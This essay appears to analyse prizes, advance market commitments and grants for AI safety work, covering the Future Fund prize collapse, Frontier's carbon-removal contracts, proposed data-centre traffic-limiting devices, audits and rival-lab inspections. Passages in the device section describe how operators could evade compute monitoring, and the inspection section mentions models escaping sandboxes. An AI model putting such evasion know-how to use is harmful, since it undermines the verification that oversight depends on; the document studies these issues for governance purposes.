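On 23 September 2022, the Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million to people who could change its mind about AI. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) explained that the fund was about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars based on difficult judgements that too few people had examined.

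The prizes were for changing the fund's own probability estimates. The fund estimated that if someone developed AI by 2070 that could cheaply replace all human labour, there was a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it, with disastrous and permanent results. An analysis that moved this estimate down to 7% or up to 35% would win $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million.

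Only the judges could know whether an essay had changed their minds, and they could save up to $1.5 million by saying that it hadn't. To reassure entrants, the fund arranged for a jury of superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, to review some entries. If the jury thought an entrant deserved one of the largest prizes and the fund disagreed, the entrant would get at least $200,000. The fund also promised at least six awards, worth a minimum of $195,000 if nobody won a larger prize. But it kept the final decision, allowed no appeals and disclaimed liability for damages.

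The jury addressed the risk of unfair judging by the fund, but nothing protected entrants if the fund ran out of money. FTX filed for bankruptcy seven weeks after the announcement and six weeks before the deadline. The fund's staff resigned. Nick Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, told entrants that the prizes were now very unlikely to be paid and suggested that they save their work for another contest.

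Open Philanthropy, which also made large grants on AI risk, was organising that contest. Schukraft (2022) publicised it on 21 November in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* and accepted any work first posted after the day of the Future Fund's announcement. Open Philanthropy said its prizes would be much smaller, but hoped they would encourage people to share work they had already started.

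The results came in September 2023, a year after the original offer. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports 135 submissions and six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000. The total of $225,000 was slightly more than the fund's guaranteed minimum, but the top prize was a thirtieth of the Future Fund's largest offer. The original entrants also had to compete with people who had five more months to write. They had no right to a second chance and got one because another funder chose to help.

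Schukraft acknowledged that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 outside the contest to the Forecasting Research Institute, for a 2022 tournament in which participants estimated the risks of human extinction and other catastrophes. Open Philanthropy considered the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI. The award was in effect a retroactive prize for work that the contest would have missed under its rules. It probably did little to motivate the institute, which had already been recommended for $6.3 million in grants from Open Philanthropy.

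### Where to keep the money

Kremer advised vaccine sponsors that clear rules on eligibility and price matter much more than a separate account. That makes sense for governments, which rarely go bankrupt. But the Future Fund's entrants needed protection from their sponsor's bankruptcy, and Delaney now recommends a reputable funding body that is very unlikely to go bankrupt. Even a separate account may not be completely safe, since a bankrupt donor's creditors can sometimes reclaim recent gifts.

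The World Bank held donors' money for the pneumococcal AMC in trust, so GSK and Pfizer did not have to rely on each donor's finances separately, as the Center for Global Development explains. But the trust covered only the subsidy, and the firms still depended on Gavi's future fundraising for most of their revenue.

In 2026 the Center for Global Development proposed a permanent institution, an "AMC bank", to standardise contracts, hold money for long periods, arrange independent checks and make payments for many schemes. The World Bank and similar institutions could host some commitments, but others fall outside their remit or are too small to justify their own trust fund. The new bank's host is undecided.

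None of the seven schemes the Center hopes to finance concerns AI. The cheapest, for sensors that test drinking water, would cost about $12 million, which is more than any of the AI safety contests described above has paid out. Safety prizes as small as these would benefit even more from a shared institution. An AMC bank could make sure the money was available, but somebody would still have to decide which work deserved it. The Corrigibility Research Fund already separates some of these roles. Harms recommends the winners, and Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that houses the fund, controls the money and approves each payment. But nobody has guaranteed the fund's future beyond 2026, so researchers can't count on later prizes.

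Many of the people who might pay for larger safety prizes have their wealth in AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that a further $40 billion a year in donations depended on two companies' stock-market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter relayed Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Another thought a crash might matter less because safety funding would be worth much less in such a world. Even if so, that wouldn't help a researcher who had already done the work and was counting on a prize.

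If a sponsor kept the money for a $10 million prize in AI shares, and those shares had a 10% chance of falling by 80% but would otherwise cover the prize in full, the expected payment would be $9.2 million. A large investor could easily absorb that risk, but a small laboratory that had borrowed against the prize might not survive being paid only $2 million.

If the sponsor moves the money somewhere safer, it gives up the growth that was supposed to make paying later cheap. If a team would accept $1 million today but needs a 20% annual return to wait two years, the sponsor has to promise it $1.44 million. If the sponsor's AI shares doubled every year, it would need to set aside only $360,000 now. In a safe trust earning 4% a year, it would need about $1.33 million, which is more than the $1 million it would cost to pay the team today.

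## Purchase commitments for AI safety products

An advance market commitment (AMC) needs a product, a quantity and a user, as well as a secure trust to hold the money. Donors to the pneumococcal vaccine AMC had a vaccine in late-stage trials, a forecast of 200 million doses a year and 73 countries to supply. AI safety has no comparable scheme yet, so the closest working model comes from climate policy.

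### Frontier and the market for carbon removal

Frontier, a group of buyers led by the payments company Stripe, pays suppliers to take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it permanently. Few companies would pay for this on their own, because removing a tonne benefits the buyer no more than anyone else. Frontier launched in 2022 with $925 million. In June 2026 its buyers, including Google, Shopify and Anthropic, committed another $915 million, bringing the total to $1.8 billion (Frontier, *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth*, 2026).

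Frontier offers early-stage companies small prepurchases or research grants. It pays for prepurchased tonnes in advance and may never receive them, so this part of the scheme is effectively push funding. More mature companies get an offtake, a contract to buy a set quantity at an agreed price and pay on delivery. Offtakes made up $254 million of the $264 million that buyers contracted in 2025, according to Frontier's *Annual update 2025*. In one, Frontier arranged for its buyers to pay Arbor $41 million for 116,000 tonnes between 2028 and 2030, or about $353 a tonne. Arbor makes electricity from waste biomass and captures the carbon.

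In October 2026, Frontier's *Progress* listed contracts for 1.84 million tonnes of carbon removal, at an average of $370 per tonne, and deliveries of 91,837 tonnes, or 5%. Frontier warns that some of the rest may never arrive. The low figure doesn't show that the scheme is failing, because many of the contracts have years to run and buyers pay nothing for a failed offtake. Deliveries are also rising quickly, with about 64,000 tonnes arriving since November 2025.

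The history of measurement in carbon removal is encouraging for AI safety. When Frontier started, permanent carbon removal had no independent registries and no agreed methods of measurement. Registries have since verified deliveries from every major type of removal, including crushed rock on farmland, so a buyer can sign contracts before the checks are mature. But everyone already agreed what a tonne of carbon dioxide was and lacked only the means of measuring it. The checks may also weaken as the industry grows. Frontier thinks crushed-rock companies will have to move from soil measurements to computer models to reach a large scale, and a supplier can bias a model's results more easily than a soil sample's.

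Frontier relies on expert judgement more than the vaccine donors did. It has reviewed over 500 companies and chooses which ones get contracts, so a company can't earn one just by meeting a published standard. This protects the buyers from clever but useless entries, but it also weakens the incentive, because a company with a good product may still not be chosen.

Nobody knows how much of the carbon removal industry's growth Frontier caused. Frontier counts hundreds of companies today, up from about a dozen in 2022, but XPRIZE's carbon competition and new government policies arrived in the same years. Quartz (2026) reports that total sales of carbon removal credits are approaching $12 billion, and Frontier's contracts are less than a tenth of that.

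### Four products a sponsor might buy

Delaney suggests an advance market commitment for a set number of devices that would stop data centres from training new AI models while still letting them run existing ones. A sponsor could also consider commitments to buy secure computing clusters, audits and interpretability tools.

| Product | Possible specification | Test | Buyer | Likeliest way to game it |
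|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre device | Makes training 100 times slower and running models at most 2% slower | Engineers try to train a model despite it | Data-centre operators or governments | Train on chips that the device doesn't cover |
| Secure cluster | Lets rivals check a secret model while leaking at most 1,000 bits a second | Experts from each side try to smuggle data out | Governments, or several AI companies together | Leave a leak that the testers don't know about |
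| Audit | 200 days of expert work with access to staff, records and models | A second team repeats part of the work | AI companies | Pick friendly auditors and easy questions |
| Interpretability tool | Finds 90% of planted faults with 1% false alarms | Organisers compare its results with an answer key | AI companies and auditors | Learn how the organisers plant faults |

The device suits an AMC best, because engineers can test it and a data centre would need many copies.

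### How the device would work

The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about AI, has argued for refitting data centres in this way. In its *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040 and would need some way to check each other's chips.

Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange updates to the model's weights. Users of a finished model mostly send and receive text, which takes far less bandwidth. A device that limits traffic can therefore obstruct training while barely affecting ordinary use. If each rack could send only 10 megabytes a second, a single update to a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take about 28 hours to send.

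*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes limits that would make large training runs about 100 times slower. Operators could add them to chips already in use, but inspectors would need to enter the building to check them.

The device could also keep records. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, describes equipment that copies the traffic on a link and reduces each message to a short fingerprint, which can later confirm what the message was without revealing it. The operator keeps the originals. Inspectors then pick some fingerprints at random and ask the operator to show that the programs it declared would produce those messages. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* relies on random sampling too, which keeps the checking cheap. If inspectors check a fraction s of all computations,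 the chance that k forbidden ones all escape is

(1 − s)^k

If they check one computation in a thousand, an operator that runs 3,000 forbidden ones has only about a 5% chance of escaping.

Cankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's external links would cost less than 0.01% of the facility's total cost, and taps on its internal links roughly 0.2% to 1.5%. Much of the technology already exists, and stock exchanges use similar equipment. But engineers still need to find out whether optical signals stay strong enough after a tap splits them, how quickly factories could make secure taps, and what work an operator could still do in secret. Secure taps are closer to being ready than a malaria vaccine was when Kremer and Glennerster proposed AMCs, but further from it than the pneumococcal vaccines were.

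Even a device that works perfectly might not stop training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) acknowledges that a tap on a cluster's outside links doesn't directly prevent a secret training run, though it makes the results hard to get out. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from many scored attempts at a task, needs little communication. A developer could generate the attempts on monitored chips and calculate the updates on a small hidden cluster.

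The quantity to buy is hard to choose because devices on 95% of the world's chips might achieve little if the other 5% can do the updates. Carbon removal doesn't have this problem, since removing a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same good whoever removes it. At a minimum, the sponsor should pay only for fully covered sites, because ten uncovered racks could undo the benefit of covering a thousand.

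An even bigger problem is that the buyer may not want the product to work. Builders want cement that sets and health ministries want vaccines that work, so they refuse to buy bad products, which protects the sponsor. A data-centre operator might prefer a device with a hidden flaw, because the device is meant to restrict what the operator can do. Asking operators to pay part of the price would not screen out bad devices, and might favour them. The device has to be chosen by somebody who wants the restriction to hold, such as a government that has signed an agreement with a rival.

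### A draft contract

The quantities and prices in this draft are invented, but they show what a sponsor would have to settle.

| Term | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|
| Product | A sealed kit that limits and records the network traffic of one rack |
| Ordinary use | Approved models run at most 2% slower |
| Training | A reference model takes at least 100 times longer to train, by the best method that attackers can find |
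| Records | The kit misses no messages in a 30-day trial |
| Tampering | Two teams, each with three months and $3 million, fail to defeat the kit without detection |
| Price | $30,000 including fitting: $10,000 from the operator and $20,000 from the fund |
| Quantity | 10,000 kits, with up to 5,000 from each of two suppliers |
| Guarantee | The fund buys the first 1,000 kits from each supplier at the full price |
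| Payment | Due once inspectors confirm that kits cover every rack on the site |
| Disputes | Three engineers decide, and both sides agree on them before work starts |
| Expiry | Unspent money returns to the donors after seven years |

The training test has to account for clever attackers. Researchers already know how to compress updates and send them less often, and compressing them a hundredfold would cut the 28 hours to about 17 minutes. If the contract named one standard training method, a supplier could pass by blocking only that method.

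If a rack costs $4 million, the kit adds 0.75% to its cost, which is within Cankaya's target of less than 1% of the cost of the computing it monitors. The fund would pay at most $232 million: $200 million in top-ups, $20 million to cover the operators' share of the guaranteed kits, and $12 million for the attacks.

Now take a supplier that would spend $20 million on development and has a 50% chance of passing the tests. Each kit costs it $12,000 to make and fit, which leaves $18,000 from the price. Sales of 5,000 kits would bring in $90 million above those costs. If the money arrives four years later on average, and the supplier needs a 15% annual return, the entry condition from the first section gives

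0.5 × $90 million ÷ 1.15⁴ = $25.7 million

That is more than $20 million, so the supplier should enter if it is sure to sell every kit, but the fund guarantees only the first 1,000. To break even, the supplier needs to expect sales of nearly 3,900 kits if it passes, which requires a 72% chance that operators will buy the other 4,000. If the supplier puts that chance at 25%, the contract is worth only $10.3 million, so it stays out.

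The sponsor could attract the supplier by raising the top-up from $20,000 to about $37,000, but the kit would then cost more than 1% of the rack's price. The sponsor could instead guarantee about 3,520 kits from each supplier. The maximum bill would rise only to about $282 million, but if both suppliers succeeded and no operator wanted a kit, the sponsor would still have to spend $211 million on kits, compared with $60 million under the original guarantee.

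A sponsor could reduce the risk by starting with Delaney's other suggestion, a prize for a working prototype. Cankaya also wants a demonstration first. Spending a few million dollars this way would show whether the tests make sense before anyone committed $232 million based on them.

### Clusters, audits and software

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes combining monitoring devices with a data centre that both sides have verified, where they could check each other's declarations without revealing secrets. It describes such a system as possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

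A precise specification can miss part of the danger, as with the leakage limit for a secure cluster. At 1,000 bits a second, copying a trillion-byte model would take about 250 years, but a page of text describing a valuable training method would leak in less than half a minute. The sponsor could set a lower limit, though the testers might still overlook a hidden transmitter.

The world might need only two or three such clusters. An AMC encourages suppliers to build capacity for many units, so it would add little here. Governments could instead hire a builder and pay in stages.

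An advance market commitment (AMC) suits audits better than a prize does, because audits need a continuing supply of skilled people. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge what AI companies say about safety. Their definition of auditing calls for checking those claims against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to private information. It covers a company's internal use of AI and its information security as well as the products it sells.

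A sponsor could easily check that auditors had spent 200 days inside a company and seen the records they asked for, but not how thoroughly they had looked. To test this, the company could plant a few weaknesses, with the sponsor's knowledge, and part of the auditors' fee could depend on finding them. The contract should also be short. Krywko reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so under a ten-year contract like the vaccine makers', the sponsor could still be paying for obsolete audits in year eight.

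Technical work on evidence might make audits easier to check. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about an AI system without unrestricted access to it. They are potential suppliers in a field that has few customers.

Purchase commitments fit interpretability tools less well, because software costs almost nothing to copy. The vaccine makers needed assurance before they built factories, but a laboratory with a working tool can supply every AI company the next day. Paying for each licence would reward sales effort and might slow the tool's spread. If payment were for each use, a company could run the tool on every model and ignore the alarms. A prize that required the winner to release the tool would suit these tools better, and the answer-key test would decide who wins.

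### Paying rivals to inspect each other

In October 2026 the non-profit SFC offered $5 million to $20 million to non-governmental organisations for arranging safety inspections between leading AI companies. 杨 (2026), in *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*, reports that the investor Jaan Tallinn will put in at least $5 million. Tallinn will add $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to $5 million more, so $10 million from them would bring the total to $20 million.

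The inspections cover dangers that arise before a company releases a model, such as theft from the laboratory or the model's escape from a sandbox, the closed environment where developers test it. An independent body with auditing expertise starts each inspection and is mainly responsible for it. It hires a rival AI company to supply specialists, computing power and AI tools. The company under inspection has to agree.

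This is a sensible response to a shortage of expertise, because many of the people who know how to secure a leading AI laboratory work at a rival. The rival also has a reason to care, since a stolen or escaped model could threaten its own staff and systems.

But the prize pays for carrying out an inspection, so an organiser could complete every required step and leave both companies about as vulnerable as before. Companies that take turns inspecting each other may learn to be lenient. The company under inspection also has reason to keep a competitor away from its most valuable work, which may be the work that most needs protecting.

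The arrangement does allow a useful check on thoroughness, because it involves two sets of inspectors. If the supervisor's team and the rival's team search separately, the sponsor can estimate how many weaknesses exist:

total ≈ (found by the first team × found by the second) ÷ found by both

Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The estimated total is 20. The teams have found 16 different weaknesses between them, so about four remain. The estimate will be too low if some weaknesses are hard for everyone to find. The teams could also cheat by sharing their findings. If each handed in the full list of 16, the estimated total would be 16, and it would look as if they had missed nothing.

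The sponsor could also hold back part of the prize until another team confirms that the company has repaired the worst faults, because repairs are much closer to what the sponsor wants than findings alone. But a bonus for every repair would be a mistake, because it would pay most for inspecting badly run laboratories and might tempt a company to leave some easy faults in place to be found.

Even a mediocre first inspection could be worth several million dollars if it persuaded rival companies to allow inspections too. It would also produce a list of real weaknesses, which a later sponsor could use to write a better specification. Whether a tenth inspection was worth the same amount would depend on what the first nine had changed.

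### Whether anyone wants these products

*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a set of voluntary safety commitments that six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed on 29 September 2026. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They will also form internal teams to monitor model safety by then, and aim to hold a board-level review of compliance by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the commitments remain voluntary and that the audits have no completion deadline.

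These six companies will now need auditors, and they can afford them. An AMC that topped up the price would mostly replace money the companies were about to spend. A donor could do more good by paying for what the companies have less reason to buy, such as a second audit by a team they didn't choose. Paying the first auditor through an independent fund would also help, because an auditor whose income depends on the client's goodwill has a reason to be lenient.

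For other products, companies may prefer to do the work themselves. Anthropic already builds its own interpretability monitors, and a chipmaker could add traffic controls to its next product. An AMC open to any supplier would have to pay these companies too, possibly for work already under way. Excluding them might shut out the firms best able to deliver.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, offers a formal account of why a company might spend too little on safety. In the model, one company provides an AI system to several competing businesses, and those businesses bear the cost of its accidents. The avoidable part of that cost is

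b ÷ n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety training data, b is how much accidents matter to the business, and β is how quickly more data helps. If β is one half, the provider needs four times as much data to halve the cost.

The provider faces the same hold-up problem as the vaccine makers, because it chooses how much to invest in safety before it bargains with the businesses over fees. Suppose $10 million of safety training would save customers $15 million, but the provider can recover only half the saving through higher fees. It would get back $7.5 million, so it wouldn't invest. A sponsor could change that decision by paying a little over $2.5 million.

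Tsoy finds that competing businesses that use the model, by contrast, generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wants an advantage over the others. So the case for outside money is stronger for the company that builds the model than for its customers.

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors such as bad advice and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Customers notice everyday errors and will pay something to avoid them. Most people harmed by a catastrophe would not be customers, so fees would capture very little of the benefit and the sponsor would have to cover nearly the whole cost.

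The data-centre device faces the weakest demand of all, because it takes away the operator's ability to train models. If that cut the value of a $4 million rack by just 5%, the operator would lose $200,000. A $20,000 top-up is only a tenth of that loss, so the draft contract could lower the device's price without making operators want it.

### A commitment or a rule

A government could create the missing demand by requiring operators to buy the kit. If operators paid the full $30,000 for each kit and donors paid nothing, a supplier that expected to sell 4,500 would value the opportunity at about $23 million, more than the $20 million it would spend on development.

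However, the supplier would have to trust the rule several years before anyone enforced it, and politicians can delay or repeal a rule. Money held in trust is easier to rely on. Governments may also hesitate to require a device that nobody has built. Cankaya argues that international agreements on AI are unlikely to succeed without credible ways to verify them, so a working device might help persuade governments to adopt the rule that would create demand for it.

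Rules also have drawbacks. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard increases investment, but a strict one lowers profits and may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. A legal requirement also gives buyers a reason to look for the cheapest product that passes. The draft contract's attack teams would be just as necessary under a law, and someone would still have to pay them.

Rules are more likely to come first for audits. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing its frontier AI law to influence AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. If regulators came to expect independent checks of what companies disclose, auditors would have regular customers without a donor's help.

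Nobody has yet made a commitment like the one in the draft, but its cost doesn't explain why. The Center for Global Development article proposing an AMC bank, written by the director of the Market Shaping Accelerator, lists seven schemes the group designed, all for health, pandemics or the climate. Together they would cost $10 billion to $12 billion, and the draft contract would cost about a third as much as the one for a livestock vaccine. The group never tried to raise $3.5 billion for broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, despite estimated benefits of more than $1,000 for every dollar, because the sum seemed too large. An AI safety scheme would be affordable by comparison, but its designers would have to find a buyer who wants the product to work.

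Corporate buyers can pay for early carbon removal projects, but Frontier estimates that removing carbon on the scale it has in mind would cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Frontier therefore now requires each new deal to include an explanation of how lasting demand from regulation or government purchases could replace corporate purchases.

A sponsor of the data-centre device could write the same condition into its contract. The sponsor would buy the first 2,000 kits for $60 million and fit them in government and university clusters, whose owners might agree to the restriction. It would make the $160 million in top-ups for the other 8,000 available only if a government required the kits. A supplier that doubted a government would require them would still find this offer too small, so the sponsor might have to pay part of the development cost with a grant.

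## Who would compete, and the cost compared with grants

A company that makes data-centre kits can borrow against a purchase commitment, but many safety researchers can't borrow against a prize. The effect of pull funding on what people work on therefore depends on who can afford to try. Its value depends on what a grant of the same size would have bought.

### Too few people to give the money away

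Advocates of pull funding had a new argument in 2026, which was the shortage of people who knew AI safety well enough to choose grant recipients. AI companies were making many people rich, and some of them wanted to give to AI safety, but one rough estimate in March put the number of people investigating AI safety grants worldwide at 30 to 60. A prize sponsor doesn't have to choose a recipient in advance, so in principle it could spend far more money per member of staff.

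Some published figures for the wealth Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away are already too low. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that the company's seven co-founders had pledged 80% of their wealth. At the company's February valuation of $380 billion, that came to about $38 billion. After Anthropic listed its shares in November, ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) put the pledge at $112 billion.

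80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* cites a forecast that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year, but that total covers all causes, not only AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new fund if stockholders approve, but its main example of how the money could be used is helping workers displaced by AI. Many employees also can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring.

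Grantmaking has also grown faster than the argument assumes. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the field's largest funder. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It increased its funding partly by making bigger grants with fewer approvals, though it still names staff time as its main constraint.

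The same organisation expects each new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million, according to its recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. If 5% of the lower forecast went to safety, that would be about $1.9 billion a year, which between 19 and 62 extra grantmakers could handle at those rates. Hiring them would be hard for an organisation that often hires fewer people than it planned to, but the shortage is only dozens of people.

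In the comments, Scott Alexander, who has sometimes chosen grants for another fund, doubted that the staff shortage should leave money unspent, and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The reply was that some organisations want other funders, some extra spending wouldn't meet Coefficient Giving's standard, and staff can't keep re-examining every grantee. New staff would mostly look for gaps in the field and recruit founders to fill them, which takes far more time per dollar than answering applications. Someone has to find a gap before a prize can advertise it.

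### Moving the work to the judges

Prize organisers have to write the rules, look for loopholes, find entrants, answer questions and read the entries. The ELK contest paid $274,000 for 197 proposals. If the judges spent two hours on each, the contest paid out about $700 per hour of reading. A grantmaker who directs $30 million in a 2,000-hour year gives away $15,000 per hour.

That comparison makes prizes look worse because the ELK purse was so small. A $100 million prize with the same 197 entries would have awarded more than $250,000 per hour of reading. But a larger prize would attract more entries, and losing teams would have more reason to dispute the result. Prizes reliably save labour only when a computer does the scoring, as it did for the ARC Prize's 17,789 entries in 2024.

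A large prize may replace a shortage of grantmakers with a worse shortage of people who can choose the problem. A 2022 Rethink Priorities study of a possible large alignment prize relayed an estimate that at most five people were seriously comparing alignment research agendas. A sponsor would need that kind of comparison before deciding which problem deserved $100 million.

### Who can afford to lose

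The entry condition in the first section assumed a team that doesn't mind gambling. Suppose instead that a researcher cares about proportional changes in wealth, so that doubling it is as good as halving it is bad. Economists often use this assumption for people who dislike risk. The researcher should enter if

(1 − p) × log(W − c) + p × log(W − c + V) > log(W)

where W is the researcher's savings, c is the cost of trying, p is the chance of winning and V is the prize. The table gives the smallest prize worth competing for, with savings of $100,000, a 10% chance of winning and immediate payment.

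| Cost of trying | If the researcher doesn't mind risk | If the researcher dislikes risk |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $200,000 | $665,000 |
| $50,000 | $500,000 | $51 million |

The $51 million figure is only illustrative, but it shows why a larger prize is a poor way to attract people who would have to risk half their savings. Entrants will tend to have a salary, a rich backer or very low costs.

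An advance works much better. If the sponsor pays $30,000 of the $50,000 cost at the start, the researcher risks only $20,000, and the prize needed falls from $51 million to $665,000. This is the practical reason for Sayed and Snyder's mixture of push and pull. The sponsor then has to choose who gets the advance, as a grantmaker does, although a cheap first round can help it choose. DARPA did this when it paid the finalists of its AI Cyber Challenge before the final.

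### Duplication, secrecy and the wrong problems

A prize can also attract too many teams. Suppose a $20 million prize goes to one successful team, each attempt costs $1 million, and each has an independent 10% chance of success. If several teams succeed, the sponsor draws lots. Teams that don't mind risk will keep entering until there are 16, because a seventeenth would lose money on average. The sixteenth team raises the chance that anybody succeeds by only about two percentage points.

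If the result is worth $20 million to society, seven teams would have been the best number, and the other nine are mostly waste. If it is worth $100 million, the best number is 22, and the prize attracts too few teams. So duplication is a weak objection to a prize when the result is worth far more than the purse, as many safety results are. The objection is stronger when the teams all try the same thing, as sixteen of the ELK winners did.

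Secrecy may do more harm, because a team that shares a half-finished method could help a rival win the prize. A prize for the final step also tends to leave out people whose earlier work made that step possible. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that Perelman refused the money, objecting that the institute hadn't also honoured Richard Hamilton, whose earlier work was important to the proof. Delaney's smaller prizes for shared partial results would help with both problems.

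Contestants also give up other work to compete. A colleague of the Rethink Priorities author pointed out that most entrants would have to be new to alignment, since otherwise the prize would just move existing researchers from one problem to another. The colleague also doubted that the people money could persuade would be the best researchers, because established computer scientists already earn plenty and would give up a lot by switching fields. If the sponsor picks a bad question, a large prize makes the mistake worse. Rethink Priorities suggested launching only when nearly all alignment researchers accept the question, the intended entrants like it, and a determined sceptic has tried to find flaws in it.

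It also raised the concern that newcomers might accidentally discover ways to make AI more powerful, and expressed uncertainty about how to prevent this. For example, a method that lets people supervise a model on harder tasks could also make the model a better product. Grants carry the same risk, but a grantmaker can ask about it before the work starts and stop paying if the project changes direction. A prize sponsor may not learn of the discovery until the entry arrives.

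### The price of an hour's research

Rethink Priorities tried to estimate how much work a large alignment prize would attract. The researcher had no previous experience with prizes and spent about 16 hours on the study. The estimate started from somebody else's guess that people had spent a million hours on P versus NP, one of the Clay Institute's seven Millennium Prize problems. Multiplying by seven gave seven million hours for all the problems over roughly 20 years. The researcher then guessed that an alignment prize would attract a fortieth as much work in the middle case and a quarter as much in an optimistic case with a 5% chance.

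| Case | Research hours | Cost per hour, $1 billion prize | Cost per hour, $100 million prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 175,000 | $5,700 | $570 |
| Optimistic | 1.75 million | $570 | $57 |

The last column assumes that the smaller prize would attract as much work as the larger one. If it attracted 80% as much, its costs would rise to about $710 and $71 an hour. The author estimated all previous work on AI safety at about 3.1 million hours, so the middle case would have added between 5% and 6% to that total.

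The author came to distrust the Millennium Prizes as a baseline because they had been running since 2000, addressed a well-defined group of people, and had a prestige among mathematicians that an alignment prize would lack. The author thought figures from existing alignment or machine-learning contests would have been better. Mathematicians had also been working on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, so the prize can't have caused all the hours they spent on it after 2000.

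The same doubt applies to alignment. If half of the 175,000 hours came from people who would have worked on safety anyway, each additional hour would cost $1,140.

The estimate is different for the smaller contests, ELK and the AI Alignment Awards, which together paid about $340,000 for 315 entries. If an average entry took 20 hours, they paid about $54 per hour of research, close to the optimistic figure. But at that rate, spending $100 million would require about 93,000 entries, more than any panel could read. The low price also reflects the kind of work, since few people can do much more than write up an idea in 20 hours.

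The figures for the large prize assume that someone wins it. If a $100 million prize has a one-in-four chance of paying out, the sponsor's expected cost in the middle case falls to about $143 an hour, and the contestants cover the rest. Rethink Priorities warned that a sponsor keeping the money could damage the reputation of a young field. A long contest without a winner might also convince outsiders that the question was a bad one.

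### What the same money buys in grants

Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant in 2026, to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that works on rigorous alignment methods. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The $52 million resembles a stage payment, but it rewards growth rather than solving a problem. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

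If a well-paid researcher with plenty of computing costs $500,000 a year, or $250 an hour, a $100 million grant would buy 400,000 hours of work. That is more than twice the hours in the middle case for a prize of that size, and they would come from people who work full time, talk to each other and can start next month. But the funder of a grant would bear the risk of failure, so a prize may still suit a sponsor who doesn't know whom to back, if enough people can afford to enter.

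Grants can also attract a wide range of applicants, which weakens the claim that only prizes reach unknown talent. The Alignment Project, a fund run by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with winners from fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. The fund has £27 million, so the 60 awards average at most £450,000.

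This open call received more than twice as many applications as the two alignment essay contests received entries. Reviewers had to assess every application, so the call saved no expert time, but applicants risked a few days' writing rather than a whole project. More than 700 applicants received no funding. They could still compete for a prize, though people who asked for a grant probably needed the money in advance.

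Grants can also go directly to the people a large prize is meant to attract. Rethink Priorities hoped that a prize might interest winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known award in mathematics. In 2026 Coefficient Giving took 12 days to approve $10 million to help one of them, Jacob Tsimerman, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Nobody knows yet how many will join, but the grant is a tenth the size of the $100 million prize.

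### AI agents as contestants

All of these estimates count human hours, a measure of effort that can quickly become outdated. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported OpenAI's solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Daily Baltic, about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, five times the research hours in Rethink Priorities' middle case. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a researcher's, but the comparison suggests that a shortage of attempts may no longer be what limits progress on such problems.

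The run cost an estimated $10 million or more in computing and electricity. The prize was $1 million, and OpenAI said it wouldn't seek the money, so the prize can't explain the work. Putting the problem on a famous list may have done more to motivate it, because a company gets a great deal of attention for solving a listed problem.

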